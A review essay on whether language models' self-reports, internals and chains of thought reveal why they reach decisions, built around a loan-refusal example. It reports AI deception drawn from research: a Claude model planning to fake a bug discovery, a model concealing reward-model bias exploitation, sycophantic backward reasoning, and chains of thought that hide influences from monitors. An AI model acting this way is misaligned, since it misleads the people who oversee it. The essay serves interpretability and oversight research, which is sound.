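To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training from one layer after another. The preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the model that reported them accurately than in the one that did not. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores it early enough for the parts that word the report to use it. If the preference first appears in layer 49 and the wording depends mostly on layer 38, it appears too late, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones within a forward pass.

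An experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, supports this. Atkinson and colleagues found that the model's reports were poor when they trained all forty layers, but markedly more accurate when they trained only the first ten, fifteen or twenty, so that the model had to store the preferences in those early layers.

They also estimated how much each newly trained part of the model contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. Across 32 pairs of models, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. When nobody can check models' reports directly, a developer could in principle use this similarity to tell which models to believe, without understanding what they report.

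This is better evidence than a correlation between reports and choices, because it suggests that the same stored preference helps to produce both. But the setting was narrow, since the preferences were simple sums that the researchers had put in the models, and all 64 models came from the same early and late copies of one network. A similarity of 0.34 also means that much of the processing is not shared.

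### Planting a concept

Both forecasts and weights leave some doubt about which internal state the report is supposed to describe. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids this by creating the state himself. Lindsey works at Anthropic and tested its Claude models, the most capable of which at the time were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

He first finds a pattern of activations that stands for a word. For "bread", he asks the model to tell him about bread, records the activations in one layer just before it replies, and subtracts the average for many other words. Suppose the layer had only three activations, far fewer than in a real model, with values of 2, 7 and 4 for "bread" and 2, 5 and 1 on average. The pattern for "bread" would then be 0, 2 and 3. To inject it at a strength of 2, he would add 0, 4 and 6 to the layer's activations while the model handles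 an unrelated conversation.

In that conversation, Lindsey tells the model that he may have planted a thought in its network, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. An answer counts as a success only if the model responds coherently, names the right concept, and says yes before using the word. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text, as any reader could.

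Opus 4.1 succeeded in about one in five trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It did best with abstract words such as "justice" and "betrayal". The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. An alarm based on such an ability would miss most injections but rarely go off falsely.

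An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it didn't say yes more often. He also changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice after saying no, and therefore didn't have to say yes to mention bread. This change made little difference to the results.

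At low strengths, the model usually did not detect the injected concept. At high strengths, the concept dominated the response, and after an injection of "poetry" the model wrote about poetry instead of answering the question. In one trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally replied that it was an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often replied that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. The model seems to compare its reply with an internal representation of what it was about to say, so an engineer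 who alters that representation can make it report that it intended a word it did not produce.

The people who defended the photograph they had rejected were in a similar position, but the swap fooled them without any change to their brains. Lindsey's result suggests that the model is harder to fool with a swap alone, though a single absurd word is easier to disown than one of two similar faces.

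Lindsey is cautious about these results because the models usually failed, he used few prompts, and injected patterns never occur in ordinary use. He could check whether a model detected an injected concept and named it correctly, but not whether the thought felt "overly intense", as the model added, so it may have made that up. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 injections produced a response that seemed to show awareness of the concept. He also suspects that several narrow mechanisms produce the results, partly because the test with the replaced word depended on a different layer from the others.

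### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something has happened to them without identifying what it was. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Like the Claude models, these raised no false alarms. Qwen3-235B detected 54 per cent of injections at its best layer, counting only coherent replies, but it named the right concept no more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

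Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of the time it was "apple". This was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Both models tended to give common, pleasant, concrete words, as people might if they had to name something in a hurry. If the models had partly recognised the concepts the researchers had injected, they should have made related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

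The right answers seem to come from the injection itself, since an injected pattern for bread pushes a model towards talking about bread whether or not it has noticed anything. When the researchers stopped the injection as the model began its reply, it still detected about as many injections, but for patterns injected into the later layers, it mentioned the right concept much less often. Right answers also tended to come later in a reply than wrong ones. For injections into one of the layers, the wrong answer "apple" appeared after about 12 words and the correct concept after about 43. Apparently the model first said that it had detected a pattern, and the continuing injection then led it to the right word.

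Lindsey had already said that the detection was what needed explaining, so this narrows the reading of his result more than it refutes it. The narrower reading matters a great deal to the applicant, because a model with this ability could tell him that something unusual had affected its decision, but might name the missed payments for the same reason that Qwen names apples.

The open models also tended to say yes more than Lindsey had found. In many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16 per cent of the time. It said yes to the real question more often than to any of these, so some detection remains after subtracting the bias,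 but less than the raw figures suggest.

In another respect, the raw figures may be too low. Even when the models answered no, their middle layers often favoured yes much more than they did without an injection, but the last layers reversed this. A model may therefore detect a change and still answer no. Lindsey found something similar when he compared versions of the same model. Some older Claude models did better in versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests, whereas models trained only to predict text, and not as assistants, showed no net ability.

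### Monitoring or mere disturbance

Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect interference with their activations or only that their state is unusual. In Lindsey's design, every trial with an altered activation also puts the model in an unusual state, so a model that detects only the unusual state will get a perfect score for detecting interference. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the text pushes the model towards a concept and the researchers don't alter its activations. They explained the difference to four open models, which still often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. They couldn't test the Claude models, because nobody outside Anthropic can alter their activations.

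This shows that the models couldn't tell where the disturbance came from, but they may still have detected one in themselves. Someone can notice feeling jittery without knowing whether coffee or bad news is the cause. Still, Singh and colleagues are right that the result doesn't require the model to represent its own state as strange.

Singh and colleagues make a more damaging criticism of experiments by Ji-An and colleagues, which seemed to show that models could read their own activations. The models may have relied on the text instead, since the labels they had to give could also be predicted from it. In the experiments, a model sees a list of sentences with labels that researchers have computed from its activations, and has to label new sentences. The models did well, but when Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier, it did as well or better using only the words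 of each sentence, as represented before the network's first layer. When they used labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did hardly better than they would have by always giving the more common label.

Researchers similarly disagree about whether models can control their states. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and the pattern for aquariums became stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums. But the instruction contains the word, so the models may have carried it over from the text. Aoki and colleagues removed that clue by telling models only to make a score as high as possible. The models had to write the same sentence fifty times, and after each one they received a score from 0 to 100 that depended on how positive or negative their activations were.

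In some brain-imaging experiments, volunteers learn to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing which pattern of brain activity controls its size. The four open models that Aoki and colleagues tested mostly failed to learn similar control over their activations. On one set of sentences, their activations became more positive over the session whether the score rewarded positive activations, negative ones or neither. A few comparisons showed real effects, but these were small and didn't recur across models. The scoring program was right only about 73 per cent of the time, so the models had a noisy signal to learn from.

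### Training a model to describe its own processing

If models don't report their states reliably, developers can try to train them to do so. Binder and colleagues trained models to forecast their own behavior, and Plunkett and colleagues trained them to report the weights they give to different factors when making choices. Both found large improvements. Li and colleagues (2025) have trained models to explain their own computations. The danger is that a model could learn to give correct reports without relying on the states it is reporting.

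Suppose the second bank trains its model to say when the postcode has counted against an applicant. In the training files, the postcode counts against every applicant who lives east of the river. The model can then get every example right by learning to say "yes" to eastern addresses, and it will keep saying "yes" after the bank has removed the bias. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls this a causal bypass and proposes to reduce it by changing the signal the model has to report. If the engineer switches the postcode's influence on and off while the address stays the same, the model can no longer get the answer from the address.

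The same paper connects this kind of training with Lindsey's experiment. Macar and colleagues had traced some of the machinery that lets a model report an injected anomaly, and this machinery overlaps moderately with the parts that report signals arising in the model on their own. The overlap is some evidence that injection experiments are not just studying an artefact, although it comes from models trained to make such reports. The paper takes no position on whether an untrained model has privileged access to its states. It suggests training a different model to give the same reports about the first, to see whether it can do as well.

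### What would settle the matter

None of these researchers asked a model why it made a particular decision and then checked the answer against the cause. The bank's engineer could do this by combining several of the experiments. She would train a model on invented loan files with random weights, as Plunkett and colleagues did for Macbeth, and include the postcode among the factors. Suppose the model gives the postcode a weight of 60 and reports that weight. She would then use Atkinson and colleagues' methods to find the part of the network that carries this weight, and weaken it until the model's choices showed a weight of 30.

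If the report depends on the internal state, the model should now report a weight of about 30 for the postcode, although it has been given no new text. An unchanged copy, asked about the first model, should still report 60. This would answer the objection about similarity between models, because the two were identical until she made the change. An equally large change to an irrelevant part of the model should not affect the weight it reports for the postcode.

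She would still have tested only the model's ability to describe its general policy, which people could also do well. To test whether it can answer the applicant's question, she needs pairs of refused files where removing the postcode's influence would have reversed only one of the decisions. The model has to identify that file. It should do so more accurately than a copy without the postcode's influence that is given the same two files, since otherwise it may be inferring the answer from the address and the income. She should also record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as well as the word the model produces, in case it detects the influence internally but its last layers suppress the answer.

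Passing this test would show that the reason in the letter depends on the reason for the refusal, at least for the factors and the version of the model she tested. It would not prove that the model monitors itself in the strong sense that Singh and colleagues have in mind. She would have to repeat the test for each new version. Lindsey's two most capable models did best, but among the others capability and awareness were only loosely related, and later training changed the results, so nobody can assume that a newer model reports its states more accurately or less. If the bank rents its model over the internet, she can't run the test, and the bank will have to rely on the developer to do it.

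## Whether internals and written reasoning show how a model reached its answer

An engineer who doesn't trust what a model says about itself can study the activations that produced a refusal, or read the reasoning the model wrote before refusing. Neither method relies on the model's introspection. The activations include everything the network computed, but people can't understand them without further analysis. The written reasoning is readable, though it may omit what caused the refusal.

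### From numbers to features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to make a model's activations readable. A single unit in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has units and has to spread each concept over several units.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. The model uses the pattern (1, 0) for missed payments, (0, 1) for irregular income and (0.6, 0.8) for an address east of the river. An engineer who finds the values 0.6 and 0.8 can't tell whether they represent an eastern address or milder forms of both missed payments and irregular income. If she assumes that only a few concepts are active at once, the address is the better guess because it explains the values with one concept instead of two, but she could still be wrong.

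Researchers use a second network to make millions of such guesses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained one to reproduce the output of certain parts of a language model, and penalised it for using many of its units, called features, at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6, and the researchers label them by looking at the passages that activate them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024.

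The next step is to trace how the features affect one another. On a given prompt, one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the strength of their connection. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2. If a feature for naming capitals contributes another 3, the "Austin" feature receives 5. A program calculates these contributions from the prompt to the output and discards the weak ones. This typically removes nine tenths of the features but reduces the amount of behaviour explained by only a fifth.

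The trace describes the substitute network, so Lindsey and colleagues had to check it by changing the original. They asked Claude to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". According to the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two steps.

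### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit, whereas most people learn to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. One pathway produces the estimate. It includes a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway finds only the last digit. Its features detect that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and look up the fact that such sums end in 5. Claude answers 95 because it is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

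This works even if the estimate is rough, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to any estimate between 90 and 100. An estimate of 88 would have led to 85.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum in that conversation too and found the same pathways. Claude's explanation was partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no sign that it had carried anything. They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating what people write, and that the training that taught it to add did not require its method to match that explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made a similar mistake when they gave reasons that anyone might have given for liking a pair of stockings.

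The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic, such as a list of academic references in which Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. The feature is therefore part of a general procedure that Claude uses on very different kinds of text.

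### What the traces leave out

These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Part of the problem is that the substitute network is an imperfect copy. In tests on a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues' best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. The test was fairly hard because they had left out prompts on which the original was very confident. To study a particular prompt, they add corrections that make the substitute's output match the original's exactly. But nobody can interpret these corrections, and two networks can produce the same output in different ways. When the researchers made the same change to both networks,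 the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but increasingly different in later layers.

The method also doesn't explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude when the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The trace showed that Claude answered "B" because something had marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how Claude knew that 1945 was correct, which is what a user would want to know. Similarly, a trace of the decision to refuse the applicant might show that the model used the line about missed payments, but not why it picked that line from a five-page file.

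Inactive features can matter too. Claude seems to have "I can't answer this" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. If the bank's model refuses everyone by default unless something in the file suppresses the refusal, it may have refused the applicant because nothing in the file did. A trace normally includes only active features, so an engineer would have to guess which of the millions of inactive ones to add.

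### Words that a model is ready to say

Tracing follows the model's processing whether or not the model could report it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for what distinguishes the states that a model can put into words, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers first calculated how a tiny change to the activations in a layer would alter the model's chance of producing each token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand passages, which removed most effects specific to a single passage. For each token in the vocabulary, this gave them a pattern of activations that generally makes the model more disposed to produce that token. By comparing the model's activations with these patterns, they could list the words it was most disposed to produce at each point.

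Some of those words never appear in the text. The researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and "spider" appeared in the list in the middle layers. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. On fifty prompts of this type, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time.

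Most of what the network represents about a concept lies outside these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations for various concepts and split each recording into a part they could build from a few word patterns and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. They then told Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the first part with the corresponding part for another sport, the new sport was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced the remainder at the same strength, this happened in only 5 per cent.

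The researchers compare the small part to a global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run at the same time, mostly outside awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, which holds little at once and which many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has something with a similar function. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and they acknowledge that the brain's workspace depends on signals travelling back and forth, whereas information moves in only one direction during a single pass through the network. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and say the research changed partly in response to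 their questions.

### Used but not reportable

The workspace is involved in some tasks and not in others, even when they depend on the same fact. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the pattern for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence.

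In another test, Claude was given a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke its own lines in about the right place, although no number for the width appeared among the words it was ready to say. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared among them and Claude answered "46". Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not affect where Claude broke its lines.

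These results suggest that a model can report information once it is in the workspace, and that a question can sometimes bring it there. They also suggest that a model can use information without ever putting it in a reportable form. Similarly, an applicant's accent can affect a loan officer's judgement without her noticing.

The bank's engineer can't tell whether the postcode affected the decision just by checking whether words for the applicant's district appear in the list. The words may appear even if the postcode had no effect. "Spanish" appeared about as often when Claude was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language, but it affected only the naming. If no such words appear, the postcode may have acted through some other route, as the width of the lines did. When the words do appear, the engineer can test whether the pattern for that district affected the decision by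 replacing it with the pattern for another district and seeing whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the postcode may still have acted through another route.

The model may also be able to report a result but not how it got there. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, lists of the words it was ready to say included 21, then 42, then 49 in successively higher layers. It could perhaps have reported these steps, as a person could. But the lists didn't show how it added 4 and 17, and Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account of how it added numbers.

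Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. It can name only concepts that the model has a single token for. It lists words without showing how they relate, so "income", "irregular" and "refuse" could mean the model was inclined to refuse because of the income or despite it. Some lists make no sense. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic's models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

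The method has still exposed things that the model's text didn't show. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't find a bug in a program, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the list as the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything that suggested deception. Gurnee and colleagues don't conclude that the method would catch every such plan, because a model that had practised one often enough might carry it out automatically, without using the workspace.

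They also tested whether a model's readiness to say something affects what it does. They interrupted a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, during various tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with reflections based on ethical principles. They did not train its behavior in the tasks themselves. Afterwards, the model was more honest even when it was not interrupted. On a test of whether it would admit to inventing a software fault, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose to 0.22.

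Peters argued that stated reasons shape people's later decisions but not machines'. Here, a machine's readiness to state certain reasons did shape its decisions, but only after developers retrained it.

### Translating activations into sentences

A list of words leaves the engineer to work out how the words fit together, but a newer kind of tool produces whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original.

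The reward favors descriptions with real information, because a description that would fit any activations doesn't help the second model reconstruct them, but it doesn't directly reward truth. The two models could in principle develop a private code. Suppose the first always wrote "the applicant seems evasive" when the activations represented an eastern address, and the second learned to reconstruct an eastern address from that sentence. The reconstruction would be excellent, but an engineer who believed the sentence would be badly misled. The first model could also add plausible details that the second ignores, without lowering the reward.

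The best evidence for the descriptions is that they help people and programs discover things about a model. In one test, automated investigators had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that investigators with the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without access to the data that had made the model misbehave. This shows that the descriptions contain useful clues, but not what proportion of their sentences are true, because an investigator can follow up several leads and discard the false ones. The applicant would have only one sentence about his refusal and no way to check it.

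Gurnee and colleagues warn that all methods of this type risk confabulation, or descriptions with no basis in the activations. Their own word lists carry less of this risk because a fixed calculation produces them, without another language model to fill in gaps. An engineer can combine the two methods by treating a sentence as a hypothesis, finding the pattern it refers to, and checking whether changing that pattern alters the output.

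### Reasoning on the page

People can read the chain of thought directly, and it is part of how the model reaches its answer. A single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence. If a problem needs more steps, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back on the next pass. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they suppressed the patterns for words that Claude was ready to say. Claude became much worse at school mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, but did considerably better when it could write out its working, which seems to have partly replaced the suppressed patterns.

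Even when a model uses its written reasoning to reach a decision, the reasoning may not show everything that shaped the decision. The model computes every word of it from the whole file, including the parts that it doesn't mention. Suppose two applicants have the same irregular income but different postcodes, one west of the river and one east. For the man from the west, the model writes, "His income is irregular but adequate," and approves the loan. For the man from the east, it writes, "His income is irregular, which is a serious concern," and refuses. The sentence about income may well have led to the decision in both cases, but the postcode determined which sentence the model wrote, and the postcode appears in neither chain of thought.

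Lindsey and colleagues traced a case of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude had no practical way to calculate the cosine internally. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. The cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. The trace showed that Claude had worked backward from the user's 4, using the upcoming multiplication by 5 to choose a cosine that would give that answer.

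The researchers confirmed this by suppressing the features involved, which made Claude less likely to produce 0.8. They also changed the user's suggested answer, and Claude's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one. When the problem contained a square root that Claude could calculate, it reached the correct answer each time, whatever the user suggested, but the written reasoning looked equally careful in both cases.

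Most researchers lack the tools to trace a model in this way, but they can test its written reasoning from outside. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, but in most of these cases the written reasoning did not mention it.

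The bank could do the same with the note "A colleague thinks we should refuse." Suppose it adds this note to 200 files that the model would otherwise approve, and the model refuses 40 of them. If the written reasoning mentions the note in 12 of those 40, the rate of acknowledgement is 30 per cent. Some of the 40 refusals may be due to chance. If an irrelevant note about the weather leads to 8 refusals, only about 32 of the 40 are due to the colleague's opinion, and the rate of acknowledgement could be as high as 12 in 32, or 38 per cent. Either way, someone who relied on the written reasoning would miss the note's influence in most of the cases where it changed the decision.

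This test can show that the reasoning omits a cause, but reasoning that mentions the tested cause may still omit others. For example, a model that writes "my colleague recommends refusal" may also have responded to the postcode.

### Whether a reader could catch it

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still help someone watching for a particular problem. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what the model is doing. A supervisor checking whether a model is cheating on a test doesn't need a full account of its decision, as long as the cheating shows up somewhere in the text.

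How much of a model's reasoning appears in what it writes probably depends on the task. If a plan is too long to work out in a single pass, the model has to write some of it down, and a reader has a chance of seeing it. A loan refusal may require no such plan, because the model might decide to refuse based on the postcode before it writes anything. The applicant may therefore learn less from the written reasoning than someone watching for an elaborate fraud. Monitorability can also change from one model to the next, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had declined in GPT-6 Astra.

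Training can also teach a model to hide what influences its answers. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in the programs that score models' answers during training. For example, these programs gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate. The training penalised the model for mentioning the biases, and it learned to conceal that it was exploiting them when people asked. Similarly, if a developer penalised a bank's model for writing about postcodes, its reasoning could leave them out even though its decisions still depended on them.

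The concealed motive was visible inside the network. A feature for the biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of them when the researchers removed the conversational format. Still, the motive didn't fully explain what the model said. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, it answered "Chocolate". The trace showed that the features for the biases had contributed only weakly, and that most of the influence came from a habit, apparently acquired in training, of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject was cooking. Suppressing the features for the biases still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the motive did make a difference.

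### What each source makes transparent

A complete log of the refusal already gives the bank what Creel calls run transparency. The other sources make parts of that log usable to a person, and sometimes also show the general procedure or where the network carries it out.

| Source | Functional: the general procedure | Structural: how the network carries it out | Run: what happened this time | Explanatory: why this output |
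| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete log | No | No | Yes, in full | No |
| Traced features | Fragments, such as looking up the last digit of a sum | In part | A simplified version | For specialists, on some prompts |
| Words the model is ready to say | Which kinds of task use the workspace | Roughly which layers | Some of the active concepts | Only if changing a concept changes the output |
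| Activations translated into sentences | Little | Little | A description that may be false | Clues that someone has to check |
| Chain of thought | No | No | The text produced on the way to the answer | Sometimes, but the text doesn't show when |

None of these sources gives functional transparency for a whole model. The addition example comes closest, but it covers only one small skill. Structural transparency is also incomplete. Researchers can identify the features that look up the last digit of a sum, but not a part of the network that handles loans.

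The applicant wants explanatory transparency, and for that, being able to intervene matters more than being able to read. Every source in the table can suggest a wrong reason for the refusal or miss the right one, but an engineer who suspects the postcode can change it and see whether the model still refuses. Reading the internals helps most when she doesn't yet suspect anything, because it may draw her attention to a factor that neither the letter nor the chain of thought mentions.

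The applicant could not follow even a successful trace as an explanation. After the program discards the weak contributions, Ameisen and colleagues are often left with hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections for a single token of output. They group the features by hand and draw a simplified diagram, a kind of simplification that Lindsey and colleagues describe as subjective. Someone at the bank would have to do the same for the refusal and then explain the result in a letter.

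## Whether users come to understand the machine

A letter explaining a system has to leave out most of the engineer's diagram, and what to leave out depends on who will read it. Zednik uses Marr's levels of analysis to sort readers by the questions they ask. People who enter data and collect results ask what the system does, meaning which output follows from which input. People who act on the output, check that it is lawful or are affected by it ask why, by which Zednik means what the numbers correspond to in the world. Developers ask how the system gets from input to output and where in the network each step happens, because they may have to change it.

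Suppose the engineer discovers that the applicant's address caused the refusal. Four people want to know about it, and each needs a different answer.

| Who asks | What they need to know | An answer that would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clerk who enters the file | What goes in and what comes out | The format for addresses, and the score above which the bank refuses |
| The applicant | Why the bank refused him | His address counted against him, and the same record from across the river would have succeeded |
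| The regulator | Whether the address stands in for something the law protects | Refusal rates for matched files from both sides of the river, and who lives there |
| The engineer | How and where the address has its effect | The features involved, and what happens when she switches them off |

All four answers can be true, but a list of features is no use to the applicant, and the engineer can't repair the model with the applicant's letter. Zednik thinks that critics such as Zerilli and colleagues, who doubt that opacity is a serious obstacle, overlook how many kinds of people need to know something about a system.

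He also points out that applicants and regulators may not need to look inside the system, because their questions are about the world it deals with. As he reads European data protection law, the applicant may learn which factors contributed to the decision but not how the system represents or combines them. This seems right about what the letter should contain, but somebody may still have to look inside the system to check that the letter names the right factors.

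### Following the written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is in ordinary language, so it seems the easiest thing to show a user. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which of its sentences influenced later ones. They used reasoning from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, on 15 simple school mathematics problems. To find the real influences, they deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again without random variation. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it.

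Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a later sentence and four earlier ones, and readers had to pick the only earlier sentence that had influenced it. As a hint, they also saw how the later sentence would have begun without that earlier one. They chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best reader scored 48 per cent. A scientific education, experience with AI and longer thought made no detectable difference. On half the questions, at least half the readers agreed on an answer, but only about 40 per cent of these popular answers were right.

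One problem concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The model's later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" was influenced by an earlier one, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The sentence that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres is the more obvious choice, but the model didn't need it because it still had the original problem in its input.

This example also shows a limit of the test. Without that sentence, the model would have begun its next step differently but might well have reached the same total. A reader who chose the restatement could have understood the argument and still been wrong about what the model would have written next. But the applicant needs to know what influenced the model, not only whether its argument makes sense.

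Readers found Qwen-3's reasoning much harder to follow than DeepSeek-R1's. They scored 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1. A bank therefore can't assume that customers who understand one model's reasoning will understand another's.

### Feeling and predicting

People can feel that they understand a system when they don't. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave 125 people who had finished secondary school eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

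The researchers asked whether each explanation had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83 per cent of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5 per cent of the full reasoning. Yet the model had produced the reasoning while working towards its answer, and the arguments had played no part in reaching it. A feeling of understanding therefore seems to depend more on how satisfying a text is to read than on where it came from.

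A better test is whether people can predict what the system will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When the volunteers also saw the model's explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

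The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. But one volunteer was misled by an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer. The study was small, and explanations from models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, may be more useful. Still, the volunteers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy, so a bank shouldn't judge its letters by asking customers whether they found them clear.

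The bank could instead ask applicants to predict the model's decisions on altered versions of their own files, including one with an address across the river. It could compare the predictions of 100 people who had received a letter with those of 100 who hadn't. If the letter gave missed payments as the reason for a refusal that depended on the address, its readers would probably expect the new address to make no difference, and the test would show that the letter had misled them.

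### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The clerk wants to know which outputs to accept, a more modest aim than prediction. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
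| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

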